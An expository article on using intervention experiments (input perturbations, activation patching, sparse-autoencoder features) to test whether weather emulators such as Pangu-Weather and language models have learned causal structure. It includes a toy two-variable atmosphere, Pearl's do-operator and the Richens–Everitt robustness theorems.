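# Intervention experiments as evidence of learned causal structure in weather and language models

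## Weather emulators, language models and what it means to intervene on them

In an intervention experiment on a neural network, the experimenter runs the network, changes one thing, runs it again and compares the two outputs. Researchers have done this with weather emulators, which are trained on decades of past weather to forecast the atmosphere, and with language models, which are trained on a very large amount of writing to predict how a text continues. Both kinds of network learn by reducing their prediction error, without anyone programming in the equations of air motion or a grammar.

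Weather emulators and language models both predict well, but good predictions alone don't show that a network has learned what causes what. A network may forecast a storm correctly because it has learned what makes storms grow, or because it has learned which weather maps tend to follow which. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, asked whether one emulator had encoded the dynamics of the atmosphere or only a pattern matching that happens to give the smallest error. The same question applies to a language model that completes sentences about geography. Which experiment would show that a network has learned causes? The phrase "learned causal structure" is ambiguous here, since it can refer to how a model's outputs respond to a change, to the internal component that carries the effect, or to a match between internal variables and real ones.

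### How a weather emulator works

A conventional forecast comes from a physics-based model, which holds the state of the atmosphere on a grid and integrates the equations of motion forward in time. An emulator is a neural network that takes in the state of the atmosphere and returns the state some hours later, without using those equations.

"State" here means a set of maps. Pangu-Weather, the Huawei model that Hakim and Masanam tested, uses 69 of them. Sixty-five cover five quantities on each of 13 pressure levels, from 1000 hPa near the ground to 50 hPa in the stratosphere: the height at which the air reaches that pressure, temperature, humidity and the two components of the horizontal wind. The other four are surface maps of sea-level pressure, air temperature at two metres and the two wind components at ten metres. Each map has a value every quarter of a degree of latitude and longitude,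 so one state contains roughly 70 million numbers.

Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, write the general form of such a model as

$$\hat{x}_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + f_\theta(x_t,\, x_{t-\Delta t},\, \dots)$$

where $x_t$ is the present state, $x_{t-\Delta t}$ the one before it, and $f_\theta$ the network with its trained weights $\theta$. The network computes the change over the next step, and adding that change to the present state gives the prediction. To look further ahead, the program feeds the prediction back in as the new present state, so that after $n$ steps the forecast has reached $n\Delta t$.

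The Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) is the weather emulator of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It predicts the state of the weather six hours ahead from the current state and the state six hours ago. A ten-day forecast therefore takes forty passes through the network, or about two and a half minutes on a single graphics processor (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025, *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*). Pangu-Weather consists of four separately trained networks, with steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. A 32-hour forecast uses the 24-hour network once, the 6-hour network once and the 1-hour network twice.

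The training data are mostly reanalysis, a gridded reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The usual dataset is ECMWF's ERA5. Moldovan and colleagues first trained AIFS on ERA5 for 1979–2022 to predict the weather six hours ahead with the smallest squared error. They then trained it while it ran on its own output, for six forecast hours at first and eventually for 72, so that it learned to forecast from its own imperfect predictions.

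The way emulators are trained matters for intervention experiments. Beucler and colleagues point out that emulators still rely on physics-based models for their training data and usually for their starting states, so some of the physics in an emulator's behaviour comes from the equations that shaped the data. Training on squared error also smooths forecasts, because when several sharply different outcomes are possible for the next day, the forecast with the smallest expected error is their average, which is smoother than any of them.

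Low error doesn't guarantee physical consistency either. The pre-operational AIFS often forecast negative rainfall, and in places it forecast more convective rain (rain from rising, unstable air) than total rain, which includes convective rain. Moldovan and colleagues fixed this with output layers that keep such values within bounds, but they did not address conservation of mass and energy.

### How a language model works

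A language model runs a similar loop on text. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. Both add their results to the vector that is already there:

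$$r_i^{\ell+1} = r_i^{\ell} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $r_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ as it enters layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is what the attention heads add to it, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is what the MLP adds. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and the layers use it to pass information to one another.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores $z_k$ into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Given "The Colosseum is in", a competent model puts a high probability on "Rome". The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

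Emulators also have internal vectors. GraphCast, a 2023 emulator from Google DeepMind, keeps 512 numbers at each of 40,962 points on a mesh around the globe and updates them through 16 layers. In both fields, an activation is the vector a network computes at a given layer and position. The main difference is that an emulator's inputs and outputs are physical quantities with units, while a language model's are symbols, though the internal numbers are unlabeled in both.

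### Observation and intervention

In its newsletter, ECMWF highlighted a snowfall over the Gulf Coast of the United States that AIFS had forecast accurately four days ahead. Such events are very rare in the training archive or missing from it, and ECMWF took the success as a reason for confidence that the model has learned a representation of atmospheric physics. The forecast is some evidence of that, because recalling past maps would not be enough to produce it. But ECMWF only observed the model on a naturally occurring starting state, with all its features present at once, so the success cannot show which of them the forecast depended on.

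An intervention separates features that occur together in nature. Hakim and Masanam added a weak low-pressure system to average July-to-September conditions over the Atlantic and ran Pangu-Weather. The storm grew rapidly, but it decayed when they repeated the run with all the water vapour removed. No archive contains that comparison. Humid air and young hurricanes occur together in the record, so a network could forecast many hurricanes well without using humidity, and only changing the humidity alone can show whether it does.

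For language models, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, start with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Observing that a model answers "Rome" does not show which part of the network supplied the answer. To investigate this, the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, replaces one activation with its saved counterpart, and checks the scores for "Rome" and "Paris". If the score for "Paris" rises, the replaced activation carried information about the landmark. The two prompts share their grammar and type of question, so those cannot explain the shift.

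In Judea Pearl's notation, observation estimates $p(y \mid x)$, the distribution of outputs $y$ when a feature $x$ is observed. Intervention estimates $p(y \mid do(x))$, the distribution of outputs when someone sets $x$. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts common questions about a network's internals onto Pearl's ladder, which rises from association to intervention to counterfactuals, or what would have happened in a particular case. Each rung requires its own type of evidence, so correlations alone cannot answer questions about interventions.

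### The control run

The experimenter has to choose what to subtract from the perturbed run to measure the response. Meteorologists subtract the control run, which is the run without the perturbation.

With an emulator this can take some care. Hakim and Masanam wanted a calm background, so they used the average of many years of winter or summer weather, $\bar{x}$. An emulator does not leave such a state alone. Fed with $\bar{x}$, the network $N$ returns something slightly different, and over many steps that drift would mix with the effect of the perturbation. They therefore measured the drift over one step, $d = N(\bar{x}) - \bar{x}$, and removed it at every step:

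$$x(t+1) = N(x(t)) - d + f$$

The term $f$ is an optional push, such as a little heat added to the tropical air at each step. Without a push or an initial disturbance, every step gives $N(\bar{x}) - N(\bar{x}) + \bar{x} = \bar{x}$, so the state stays at the background $\bar{x}$. Any departure from the background is therefore the network's response to the push or disturbance.

Physics-based models need a control as well. *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators* (2026) compares an emulator's response to the heating from extra carbon dioxide with that of a physics-based model. The physics-based runs branch off from the long control run that supplied the emulator's training data, starting in years not used for training. In language-model work, the unpatched run on the same prompt serves as the control.

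### Input, activations or training data

An experimenter can change a network's input, its activations, or the data on which it trains.

Weather researchers mostly intervene by changing the input. Each input number has a name, a unit and a continuous scale, so it makes sense to warm a patch of air by a tenth of a degree or deepen a low by five hectopascals. Theory often predicts what should follow. Where it doesn't, researchers can try the same experiment with a physics-based model, although Hakim and Masanam point out that setting one up is a significant undertaking. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train emulators, can also compute gradients, which measure how strongly any forecast quantity depends on each input number.

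The model's inputs limit which interventions are possible, though. AIFS has no carbon dioxide input, so experimenters cannot raise carbon dioxide and observe how the model responds. For climate use, Beucler and colleagues require at minimum that external drivers enter the model explicitly enough for an experimenter to vary them one at a time.

No token lies halfway between "Louvre" and "Colosseum". Swapping one word for another can change tone, length and topic along with the fact of interest, and no equation predicts how far the output should move. Activations, by contrast, are continuous, and anyone who has the model's weights can read and overwrite all of them. Heimersheim and Nanda list the usual targets from coarse to fine: the whole residual stream at one layer and position, the output of one MLP or attention head, and then single neurons or the learned features described below. They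 advise starting coarse. Language model researchers can thus choose precisely where to intervene, but they lack the independent answer about what should happen next that weather researchers usually have.

Weather researchers have been slower than language model researchers to study the hidden states of their networks, and such research is recent. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* that interpretability work in weather and climate has largely related predictions to input variables and regions.

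Changing the training data is the most thorough option, but it takes the most computing because each variant needs its own training run. An experimenter could remove every strong hurricane from the archive, retrain the emulator, and test whether it can still forecast one. An experimenter could also train a language model only on transcripts of a game whose true state is known at every move. Training AIFS takes about three days on a European supercomputer, compared with minutes for a forecast, and training a large language model takes far more computing.

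An edited input or activation can also be off-distribution, meaning that it resembles nothing in the network's training data. For example, Hakim and Masanam's averaged winter atmosphere is smoother than that of any real day. A strange response to it may reflect how unusual the input is, but a sensible response is harder to explain by memorised maps.

### Probes and sparse autoencoder features

Researchers often use two observational tools alongside interventions to read activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from one layer's activations, such as whether the landmark in a prompt is in Italy. If the probe works on new prompts, the information is present at that layer, but the model may not use it.

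A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into parts without deciding beforehand what to look for. It learns a large dictionary of directions, such that a weighted sum of a few of them approximates any activation. Liu and colleagues applied it to GraphCast's 512-number activations $h$:

$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_{k=1}^{4096} z_k d_k$$

The $d_k$ are the learned directions, called features, and $b$ is a constant vector. At each mesh point only 32 of the 4,096 weights $z_k$ are nonzero, few enough to inspect one by one. Liu and colleagues compared where each feature is active with the recorded positions of 205 tropical cyclones and found one feature that overlaps them fairly well. The best-matching feature and the quality of its match both change with the autoencoder's random seed. The match is a correlation, so testing whether GraphCast uses the feature requires changing it and observing the effect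 on the forecast.

### How old the tested models are

Weather agencies now use emulators in operational forecasting. ECMWF put AIFS into operation alongside its physics-based model on 25 February 2025 (ECMWF, 2025), and on 1 July it added a version that produces 51 forecasts at a time. The American weather agency NOAA now runs its own AI models too, as Jacobs reports in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power*.

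Much of the experimental evidence comes from older emulators. FourCastNet dates from 2022, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast from 2023, and Liu and colleagues were still studying GraphCast in 2026. ECMWF stopped running all three, along with Microsoft's Aurora, when the second version of AIFS went live on 12 May 2026. Newer emulators have different training objectives and variables, so a correct response from Pangu-Weather is a reason to expect the same of a current emulator, but the current emulator still has to be tested. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) describes deeper evaluation of how emulators respond to perturbations as "not yet standard practice".

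The newest designs may also make the input harder to edit. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) presents a system that forecasts directly from observations, without first estimating the state of the atmosphere. To warm the tropics in such a model, an experimenter would have to work out what every satellite and weather station would have measured if the tropics had been warmer.

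## What "learned causal structure" can mean

A researcher who says that a network has learned causal structure may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The response claim concerns outputs. Let $F$ be the rule by which the real system moves one step forward, $N$ the network, and $\delta$ a change to the starting state $x$. The claim is that

$$N(x+\delta) - N(x) \approx F(x+\delta) - F(x)$$

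for every $\delta$ in some stated set. The set has to be stated because a network may respond correctly to warming and wrongly to drying. Hakim and Masanam tested a claim of this kind when they removed the water vapour from a young hurricane.

The mediation claim concerns one component of the network. Let $z(x)$ be the activation that the component computes on input $x$, and let $N(x; z)$ be the output when the experimenter overwrites it with $z$. The component carries the whole effect of changing the input from $x$ to $x^*$ if

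$$N(x;\, z(x^*)) - N(x;\, z(x)) = N(x^*) - N(x).$$

If the left side is smaller, the component carries only part of the effect. Patching an activation from the Louvre prompt into the Colosseum prompt is one such experiment.

The correspondence claim is that a network's internal variables match real ones and update by the real law. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) makes the first half precise. Let $w$ be the state of the world and $\varphi(w)$ a simplified description of it, such as the position of the pieces on a game board. A network contains a model of that description if a simple function $g$, for instance a linear one, recovers it from the activations $z$, so that $g(z) = \varphi(w)$. Li and colleagues leave out how states change.

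Two of their further conditions rule out trivial matches by requiring that no equally simple function can recover the description from the input, or from the output. This excludes many findings in weather emulators, where temperature is already in the input, so finding it in the activations with a probe shows nothing new. Language models have a similar problem. Counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of the world's geography, so finding a linear map inside the network doesn't show that the network constructed it.

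### Two variables in balance

Forecast skill can be perfect while the response claim is false. Take an imaginary atmosphere with two numbers, a height $h$ and a wind $u$, whose next values are

$$h' = 0.5h + 0.2u, \qquad u' = 0.9u.$$

Suppose that $u = 2h$ in every state of the training archive. Real archives are a little like this, because wind and pressure outside the tropics stay close to a balance that geostrophic adjustment restores after a disturbance. Substituting $u = 2h$ gives $h' = 0.5h + 0.4h = 0.9h$ and $u' = 1.8h = 2h'$, so a balanced state stays balanced.

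Suppose an emulator learns $h' = 0.9h$ and $u' = 0.9u$. From any state in the archive, the emulator and the true system both reach $0.9^n h$ and $0.9^n u$ after $n$ steps. The emulator's forecast error is zero at every lead time, and additional balanced data would not change that.

The difference appears when an experimenter breaks the balance. In the control run, $h = 1$ and $u = 2$, and both systems give $h' = 0.9$. If the experimenter raises $h$ to 2 and leaves $u$ alone, the true system gives $0.5 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 2 = 1.4$, a response of 0.5 relative to the control, while the emulator gives 1.8, a response of 0.9. After five steps, the true response has shrunk to 0.03 and the emulator's to 0.59.

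| Change to the starting state | True response of $h$ after one step | Emulator's response |
|---|---|---|
| $h$ up by 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| $u$ up by 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| $h$ up by 1 and $u$ up by 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The last row shows that not every intervention helps identify the emulator's rule. For a general change, the true response minus the emulator's is $0.2(\delta u - 2\,\delta h)$, which is zero whenever the change preserves the balance. An experimenter who perturbs $h$ and adjusts $u$ to keep the state realistic will therefore learn nothing about which rule the emulator has.

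An archive with small imbalances would not help much either. In the true system the imbalance $u - 2h$ halves at every step, so unbalanced states are short-lived and rare. If imbalances of about 0.05 remain in the data, the wrong emulator makes an extra error of about $0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.01$, which is hard to detect among other errors.

Every rule $h' = ah + bu$ with $a + 2b = 0.9$ fits the balanced archive perfectly. Gradient descent on squared error, starting from zero weights, ends at $a = 0.18$ and $b = 0.36$, because every update is proportional to the input and so keeps $b$ at twice $a$. In that emulator, raising $h$ alone would raise the predicted $h'$ by 0.18 per unit. The choice of this rule over the others that fit comes from the training procedure, not from the atmosphere.

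Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, found something similar in a simulated fluid heated from below. They trained four network designs on the same simulations, and all four forecast well, with relative errors below about 0.12 after 100 steps. They then mapped how a later temperature depended on the initial state in each network, and compared each map with one from an adjoint model, which computes the same dependence from the physical equations. On a scale where 1 means an identical pattern, the average agreement was about 0.8 for one network, 0.5 for another and 0.3 for the remaining two, one of which was the second-best forecaster. Unlike in the toy emulator example, the networks differed somewhat in forecast skill, but their sensitivities differed far more.

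### Why none of the claims implies another

Four small networks that forecast $h'$ in the imaginary atmosphere show that the three claims can come apart.

| Network | Internal computation | Output | Response claim | Mediation claim | Correspondence claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single path | $c = 0.9h$ | $c$ | false | true of $c$ | false |
| Unused copy | $c = 0.5h + 0.2u$, $d = 0.9h$ | $d$ | false | false of $c$ | true of $c$ |
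| Split path | $p = h + u$, $q = h - u$ | $0.35p + 0.15q$ | true | false of $p$ alone | true |
| Lookup table | finds the stored true answer for each state | the stored answer | true | true of the stored answer | false |

In the single-path network, the whole effect of $h$ on the forecast passes through the unit $c$, so the mediation claim is true even though the response is wrong. On archive data, a probe would show that $c$ equals the true next height. The two differ only for unbalanced states.

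The unused-copy network applies the true law in $c$, but its output does not depend on the result. Li and colleagues describe the general case, in which one part of an activation contains a model of the world and the output depends only on another part.

The split-path network's forecast is exactly right, because $0.35(h+u) + 0.15(h-u) = 0.5h + 0.2u$. The claim that $p$ carries the effect of $h$ would still be wrong, since $p$ carries 0.35 of the total 0.5 and $q$ carries the rest. The lookup table responds correctly to every change but has no variables that update by a law. Li and colleagues use such a table for tic-tac-toe to explain why they don't equate perfect prediction with having a model of the game.

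The gap between mediation and the other claims also appears in large language models. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in the 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet that was active when a text or image concerned the Golden Gate Bridge. When they fixed it at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the bridge. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) takes this as evidence that the feature has a causal role and isn't a passive correlate. The result is good support for a mediation claim but no evidence for a response claim, because raising the feature's activation in an unrelated conversation doesn't correspond to any change in the real world.

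### Causes in the network and causes in the world

All three claims use the word "cause" in the sense of what happens when someone changes something. Pearl's do-operator gives this a mathematical form. Suppose a causal graph links variables $V_1, \dots, V_n$, and $pa_i$ stands for the values of the direct causes of $V_i$. The joint probability is then the product of the terms $P(v_i \mid pa_i)$. Setting a group of variables $X$ to chosen values deletes their terms from the product, because their usual causes no longer determine them:

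$$P(v \mid do(X = x)) = \prod_{i:\, V_i \notin X} P(v_i \mid pa_i)$$

for outcomes $v$ in which $X$ has the chosen values, and zero for all others. In the imaginary archive, $h = 2$ always comes with $u = 4$, so anyone who observes $h = 2$ should expect $h' = 1.8$. If an experimenter sets $h$ to 2 while $u$ is 2, the right answer is 1.4. The emulator gives 1.8 both times, which is the correct answer to the observational question and the wrong answer to the interventional one.

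The philosopher James Woodward's interventionism has the same core. As Millière and Buckner state it in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), $X$ is a direct cause of $Y$ if some possible intervention on $X$ would change $Y$, or its probabilities, with every other variable in the system held fixed. By this test, the wind is a direct cause of the next height in the true system but not in the emulator. Some philosophers hoped to go further and define causation in terms of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes this attempt and the objection that it is circular, because to manipulate a thing is already to cause it to change. This dispute doesn't affect experiments on networks, since it is clear what it means to overwrite a number in a computer's memory.

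An intervention experiment on a model reveals causal effects within the model, which may not hold in the system it represents. Raising $h$ by 1 raises the emulator's output by 0.9, but the same change does not have that effect in the imaginary atmosphere. Chen and colleagues make the same distinction about gradients, which describe the trained forecast rule rather than the physical system. Only comparing the experiment's result with an independent answer can show whether the effect also holds in the physical system.

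For language models, even the right comparison can be unclear. Suppose a researcher edits a story so that the people in the street have opened umbrellas, and the model then gives "rain" a higher probability. The umbrellas caused the model to predict rain, though they don't cause rain in the world. The model is still right, because a reader who learns of the umbrellas should also expect rain. But if the edited story said that a shop had been handing out free umbrellas to open for a photograph, the probability of rain should hardly move. The experimenter therefore has to decide whether to treat an edit to a prompt as an observation or as an intervention in the story.

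### The argument from intervention

When a researcher concludes from an experiment that a network has learned some structure, the argument usually has four premises:

1. The intervention changed only what the experimenter intended.
2. The experimenter knows the right response independently of the network.
3. The observed response matches it.
4. A network without the structure would probably not have matched.

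The first premise is hardest to defend when someone switches off a single neuron. Millière and Buckner explain that one neuron often helps represent several unrelated things. Disabling it disturbs all of them, so a worse answer afterwards doesn't show which one mattered. Researchers can respond with controls, and *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets a demanding standard for networks that predict many steps ahead. An edit must start the intended trajectory, and the result must be distinguishable from what happens with no edit, a random edit or an edit aimed at the wrong target.

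The El Niño forecasts that Chen and colleagues examined are a hard case for the second premise. Their network predicts an index of Pacific sea temperature for 24 months from the preceding 12 months of ocean and atmosphere data, and no trusted adjoint model exists for comparison. They therefore checked whether the network's sensitivities were stable across El Niño events, whether they predicted the network's own response to larger changes, and whether they agreed with known precursors of El Niño. The wrong emulator in the two-variable example would pass the first two checks, because its sensitivity is 0.9 in every case and exactly predicts its own response. Only the third check uses evidence from outside the network, and it is looser than a comparison with an adjoint.

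What counts as a match in the third premise depends on the measure and how strict it is. The best network in the heated-fluid experiment scored about 0.8 for the pattern of its sensitivities, but the average size of its error was still about 0.6 of the size of the true sensitivity. The pattern score ignores overall strength, so a network whose sensitivities were all three times too large would still score a perfect 1. The two-variable emulator would also pass a lenient test, because its response to a raised $h$ has the right sign and fades over time. Anyone claiming a match should therefore state which quantity matched and how closely.

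Untrained language models are the hard case for the fourth premise. Causal abstraction is a method that pairs a network's activations with the variables of a proposed algorithm, then checks whether swapping activations has the effect that swapping the variables would have. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be paired with any algorithm if the pairing may be arbitrarily complicated. In an experiment with randomly initialised models, the pairing reached 100% accuracy on a task that requires working out who receives something in a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The models themselves could not do the task, and the accuracy came from the complexity of the pairing.

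The fourth premise also determines how much a match is worth. By Bayes' rule, a match multiplies the odds that the network has the structure by

$$\frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{structure})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{no structure})}.$$

If half of all networks without the structure would also match, a match can at most double the odds that a network has it, which would raise a researcher's confidence from 50% to 67%. A balanced perturbation of the two-variable system provides no evidence of the structure, because the wrong emulator matches every time.

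For weather emulators, the fourth premise is probably the weakest, because the archive is full of natural events that resemble the usual experiments. Every El Niño warms the tropical Pacific and shifts weather patterns far away, so a network that had learned only which patterns occur together might still predict the effects of artificially heating the tropics well. Perturbations that break the archive's regularities are better tests, but they also take the network outside its training distribution.

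The second premise is weakest for language models, because the correct response to an intervention is usually not known independently. Often nobody even knows what the new value of an edited activation means. Without a known correct response, the third premise cannot be tested.

### What robustness would prove

The fourth premise would be secure if no network could pass the tests without having the structure. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a result of this kind for a very demanding set of tests. In the paper's setting, an agent observes some variables of its environment, makes a decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. Forecasting fits this setting if the decision is the predicted value and the utility is the negative of the error. The agent's regret, $\delta$, is the amount by which its expected utility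 falls short of the best possible.

The tests are local interventions, which replace the value $v$ of a variable with a function of $v$ alone, for example by fixing it, shifting it by a constant or switching yes to no. They also include mixtures, in which the intervention is chosen at random. Richens and Everitt show that for almost all such environments, the optimal decisions under all these mixtures determine the causal graph and its probabilities over every variable that influences the utility. If the agent's regret is at most $\delta$, the recovered probabilities are approximate, with errors that grow in proportion to $\delta$ for small $\delta$, and the recovered graph may omit weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

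The proof works by finding the points where the agent's decision flips. Suppose the agent chooses between two options. Under intervention A, option one has an unknown expected advantage $a$ over option two. Intervention B fixes every variable, so its advantage $b$ follows directly from the utility function, which the theorem takes as known. If A happens with probability $q$ and B otherwise, the overall advantage is $qa + (1-q)b$. The experimenter raises $q$ until the agent switches options, which happens at the value $q^*$ where this sum is zero, and solves for $a$:

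$$a = -\frac{(1-q^*)\,b}{q^*}$$

With $b = 1$ and a switch at $q^* = 0.8$, the unknown advantage is $-0.25$. Repeating this with many interventions gives enough equations to work out the graph and the probabilities.

The two-variable atmosphere gives a simple example of the result. If an emulator of the form $h' = ah + bu$ makes no error when an experimenter sets $h$ and $u$ freely, it must give 0.5 from the state $(1, 0)$ and 0.2 from $(0, 1)$. So $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.2$, which is the true rule.

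The theorem makes several assumptions. The agent's decision must not affect the environment. This holds for a weather forecast but not for most robots, though Richens and Everitt expect the proof to extend to such cases. The best decision must depend on the environment, since otherwise the agent would not need to know anything about it. "Almost all" excludes finely tuned exceptions, such as a variable that changes the spread of an outcome but not its average. The strongest assumption is that the agent copes with local interventions on every environment variable, including those it cannot observe. No experiment can check all of these. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would still encode part of the causal graph, but they do not prove it.

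When its assumptions hold, the theorem shows that someone who can query the agent's decisions under every shift could reconstruct the causal model from the answers. This is less than the title suggests, because the same reconstruction would work on a lookup table that stored the right decision for every shift. So a causal model is recoverable if the response claim holds for every shift, but the theorem does not establish the mediation or correspondence claims.

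A later theorem drops the changes to the environment and asks the agent to reach new goals instead. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that can achieve sequences of up to $n$ sub-goals, with a failure rate $\delta$ relative to the best possible agent. If $P$ is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, an experimenter can recover it from the agent's choices with an error of at most

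$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.5$, $\delta = 0$ and $n = 51$, the bound is 0.1. Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need no such model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents, which need to handle only goals with two alternatives. Richens and colleagues state that their proof shows that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. They also note that reaching new goals requires less causal knowledge than adapting to a changed environment, because it doesn't require knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other.

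In a footnote they criticise experiments in which researchers edit a network's internal state and take consistent behaviour as proof of a world model. They argue that assuming a network will behave well under such interventions is nearly the same as assuming it already has a causal model, so the inference "risks circular reasoning". The objection is fair when a researcher tests a few edits and assumes the rest would work. It has less force when the researcher measures the response to each edit, because the measurements could have shown inconsistent behaviour.

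The 2024 theorem implies that if the training data do not determine the causal structure, no method can guarantee good performance under all the shifts, because such performance would reveal the structure. For example, if $u$ always equals $2h$ in an archive, an emulator trained on it can respond correctly to a raised $h$ only by luck, or because its designers supplied something the archive lacks, such as unbalanced states or a physical constraint built into the network.

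## Perturbing a weather emulator's input and comparing with known physics

Real weather is never as perfectly balanced as the two-variable archive, so an emulator could have learned from its training data how the atmosphere responds to an artificial change. In the best-known experiments on this question, Hakim and Masanam gave Pangu-Weather four classic problems in atmospheric dynamics whose outcomes meteorologists know from theory and observation.

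### Local disturbances on a steady background

Each experiment starts from the average weather of one season, $\bar{x}$, which stays steady because Hakim and Masanam subtract the emulator's one-step drift at every step. The departure from this background, $x' = x - \bar{x}$, then follows the rule

$$x'(t+1) = N(\bar{x} + x'(t)) - N(\bar{x}) + f,$$

where $f$ is the optional push, such as a little added heat.

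When there is no push $f$, the first step gives the network's output with the disturbance minus its output without it. The response claim is about how this difference compares with the real system.

Hakim and Masanam kept every disturbance local by multiplying it by a function that falls smoothly to zero at a chosen distance. They did this because physics limits how fast a signal can spread. A packet of waves travels at its group velocity, and even sound covers only about 1,200 kilometres an hour. Nothing in Pangu-Weather's training imposes such a limit, so they expected a local disturbance to change the forecast all over the globe at once. In all four experiments, the signal instead spread outward from its source.

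| Experiment | Background | Change | Falls to zero at | Other variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical heating | December–February | air between 1000 and 200 hPa warmed by 0.1 K a day, centred on 120°E | 10,000 km east and west, 15° north and south | unchanged |
| Pacific trough | December–February | lower 500 hPa height around 40°N, 150°E | 2,000 km | adjusted |
| Height only | December–February | the same height change | 2,000 km | unchanged |
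| Atlantic low | July–September | lower surface pressure around 15°N, 40°W | 1,000 km | adjusted |

"Adjusted" means that Hakim and Masanam used regression on ERA5 to estimate how every other variable usually differs from its average when the height or pressure at the reference point is unusual. They added those differences too, so the trough and the low came with their usual winds, temperatures and humidity.

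### What Pangu-Weather did

Steady heating near the equator produces a wind pattern called the Matsuno–Gill response. The heated air rises, and air near the surface flows in to replace it. The effect of the heating travels east along the equator as a Kelvin wave, which leaves low-level winds blowing back toward the heat. It travels west more slowly as Rossby waves, which leave a low-level cyclone on each side of the equator. After 20 days, Pangu-Weather's winds had this form, converging along the equator toward the western end of the heated region, with a cyclonic gyre to the north and another to the south.

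The heating also sent waves out of the tropics. After five days the 500 hPa surface had risen slightly over the heated region and fallen to the north of it. By day 20 a train of highs and lows extended across both hemispheres, with anomalies of more than 100 metres. The train was stronger in the northern hemisphere, where the winter jet stream guides such waves better. Hakim and Masanam compared the pattern with classical studies but did not check its strength.

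Hakim and Masanam used the Pacific trough to test how winter storms develop in Pangu-Weather. These storms draw their energy from the temperature contrast between low and high latitudes and often begin when a trough of low height arrives at the western end of the Pacific storm track. In the model, the trough reached the central Pacific in two days, and a surface cyclone formed east of it. By day four the upper disturbance had spread into a wave packet whose leading edge lay along western North America, ahead of the individual troughs, as theory predicts. The surface cyclone had moved underneath the upper trough, as happens in the mature stage of a real storm. Smaller warm-core cyclones formed behind it, resembling the polar lows common over the winter North Pacific. When Hakim and Masanam repeated the run with the summer average, the cyclones were much weaker and no polar lows formed.

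The height-only experiment kept just the trough's height change at 500 hPa. Outside the deep tropics, the wind normally blows along the height contours because the force toward low heights and the Coriolis effect cancel, a state called geostrophic balance. A low with no wind around it is out of balance, so the air should start to flow inward, turn, and end up circling the low. This process is called geostrophic adjustment.

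A simplified calculation gives an idea of the timing. Suppose that the height slope stays fixed and pushes on air at rest with acceleration $G$, and that only the Coriolis effect turns the air. At time $t$, the wind has the speed

$$|v| = \frac{2G}{f_c}\,\sin\!\left(\frac{f_c\,t}{2}\right)$$

and has turned clockwise by an angle of $f_c t/2$ from the downslope direction. Here $f_c$ is the Coriolis parameter, about $9.4 \times 10^{-5}$ per second at 40°N. The wind is parallel to the contours when this angle reaches 90°, after about 9 hours. Hakim and Masanam use the same figure as their yardstick and describe it as the time in which a Foucault pendulum at 40°N makes a quarter turn.

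| Time | Turn in the simplified calculation | Wind in Pangu-Weather | Height anomaly at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | – | none | −100 m |
| 1 hour | 10° | about 5 m/s, inward | −89 m |
| 3 hours | 29° | about 10 m/s, inward but turning clockwise | −74 m |
| 6 hours | 58° | nearly parallel to the contours | −58 m |

Pangu-Weather got the sequence right, but its wind turned somewhat faster than the simplified calculation predicts. The calculation leaves out the jet stream and the filling of the low, so the faster turn isn't necessarily an error.

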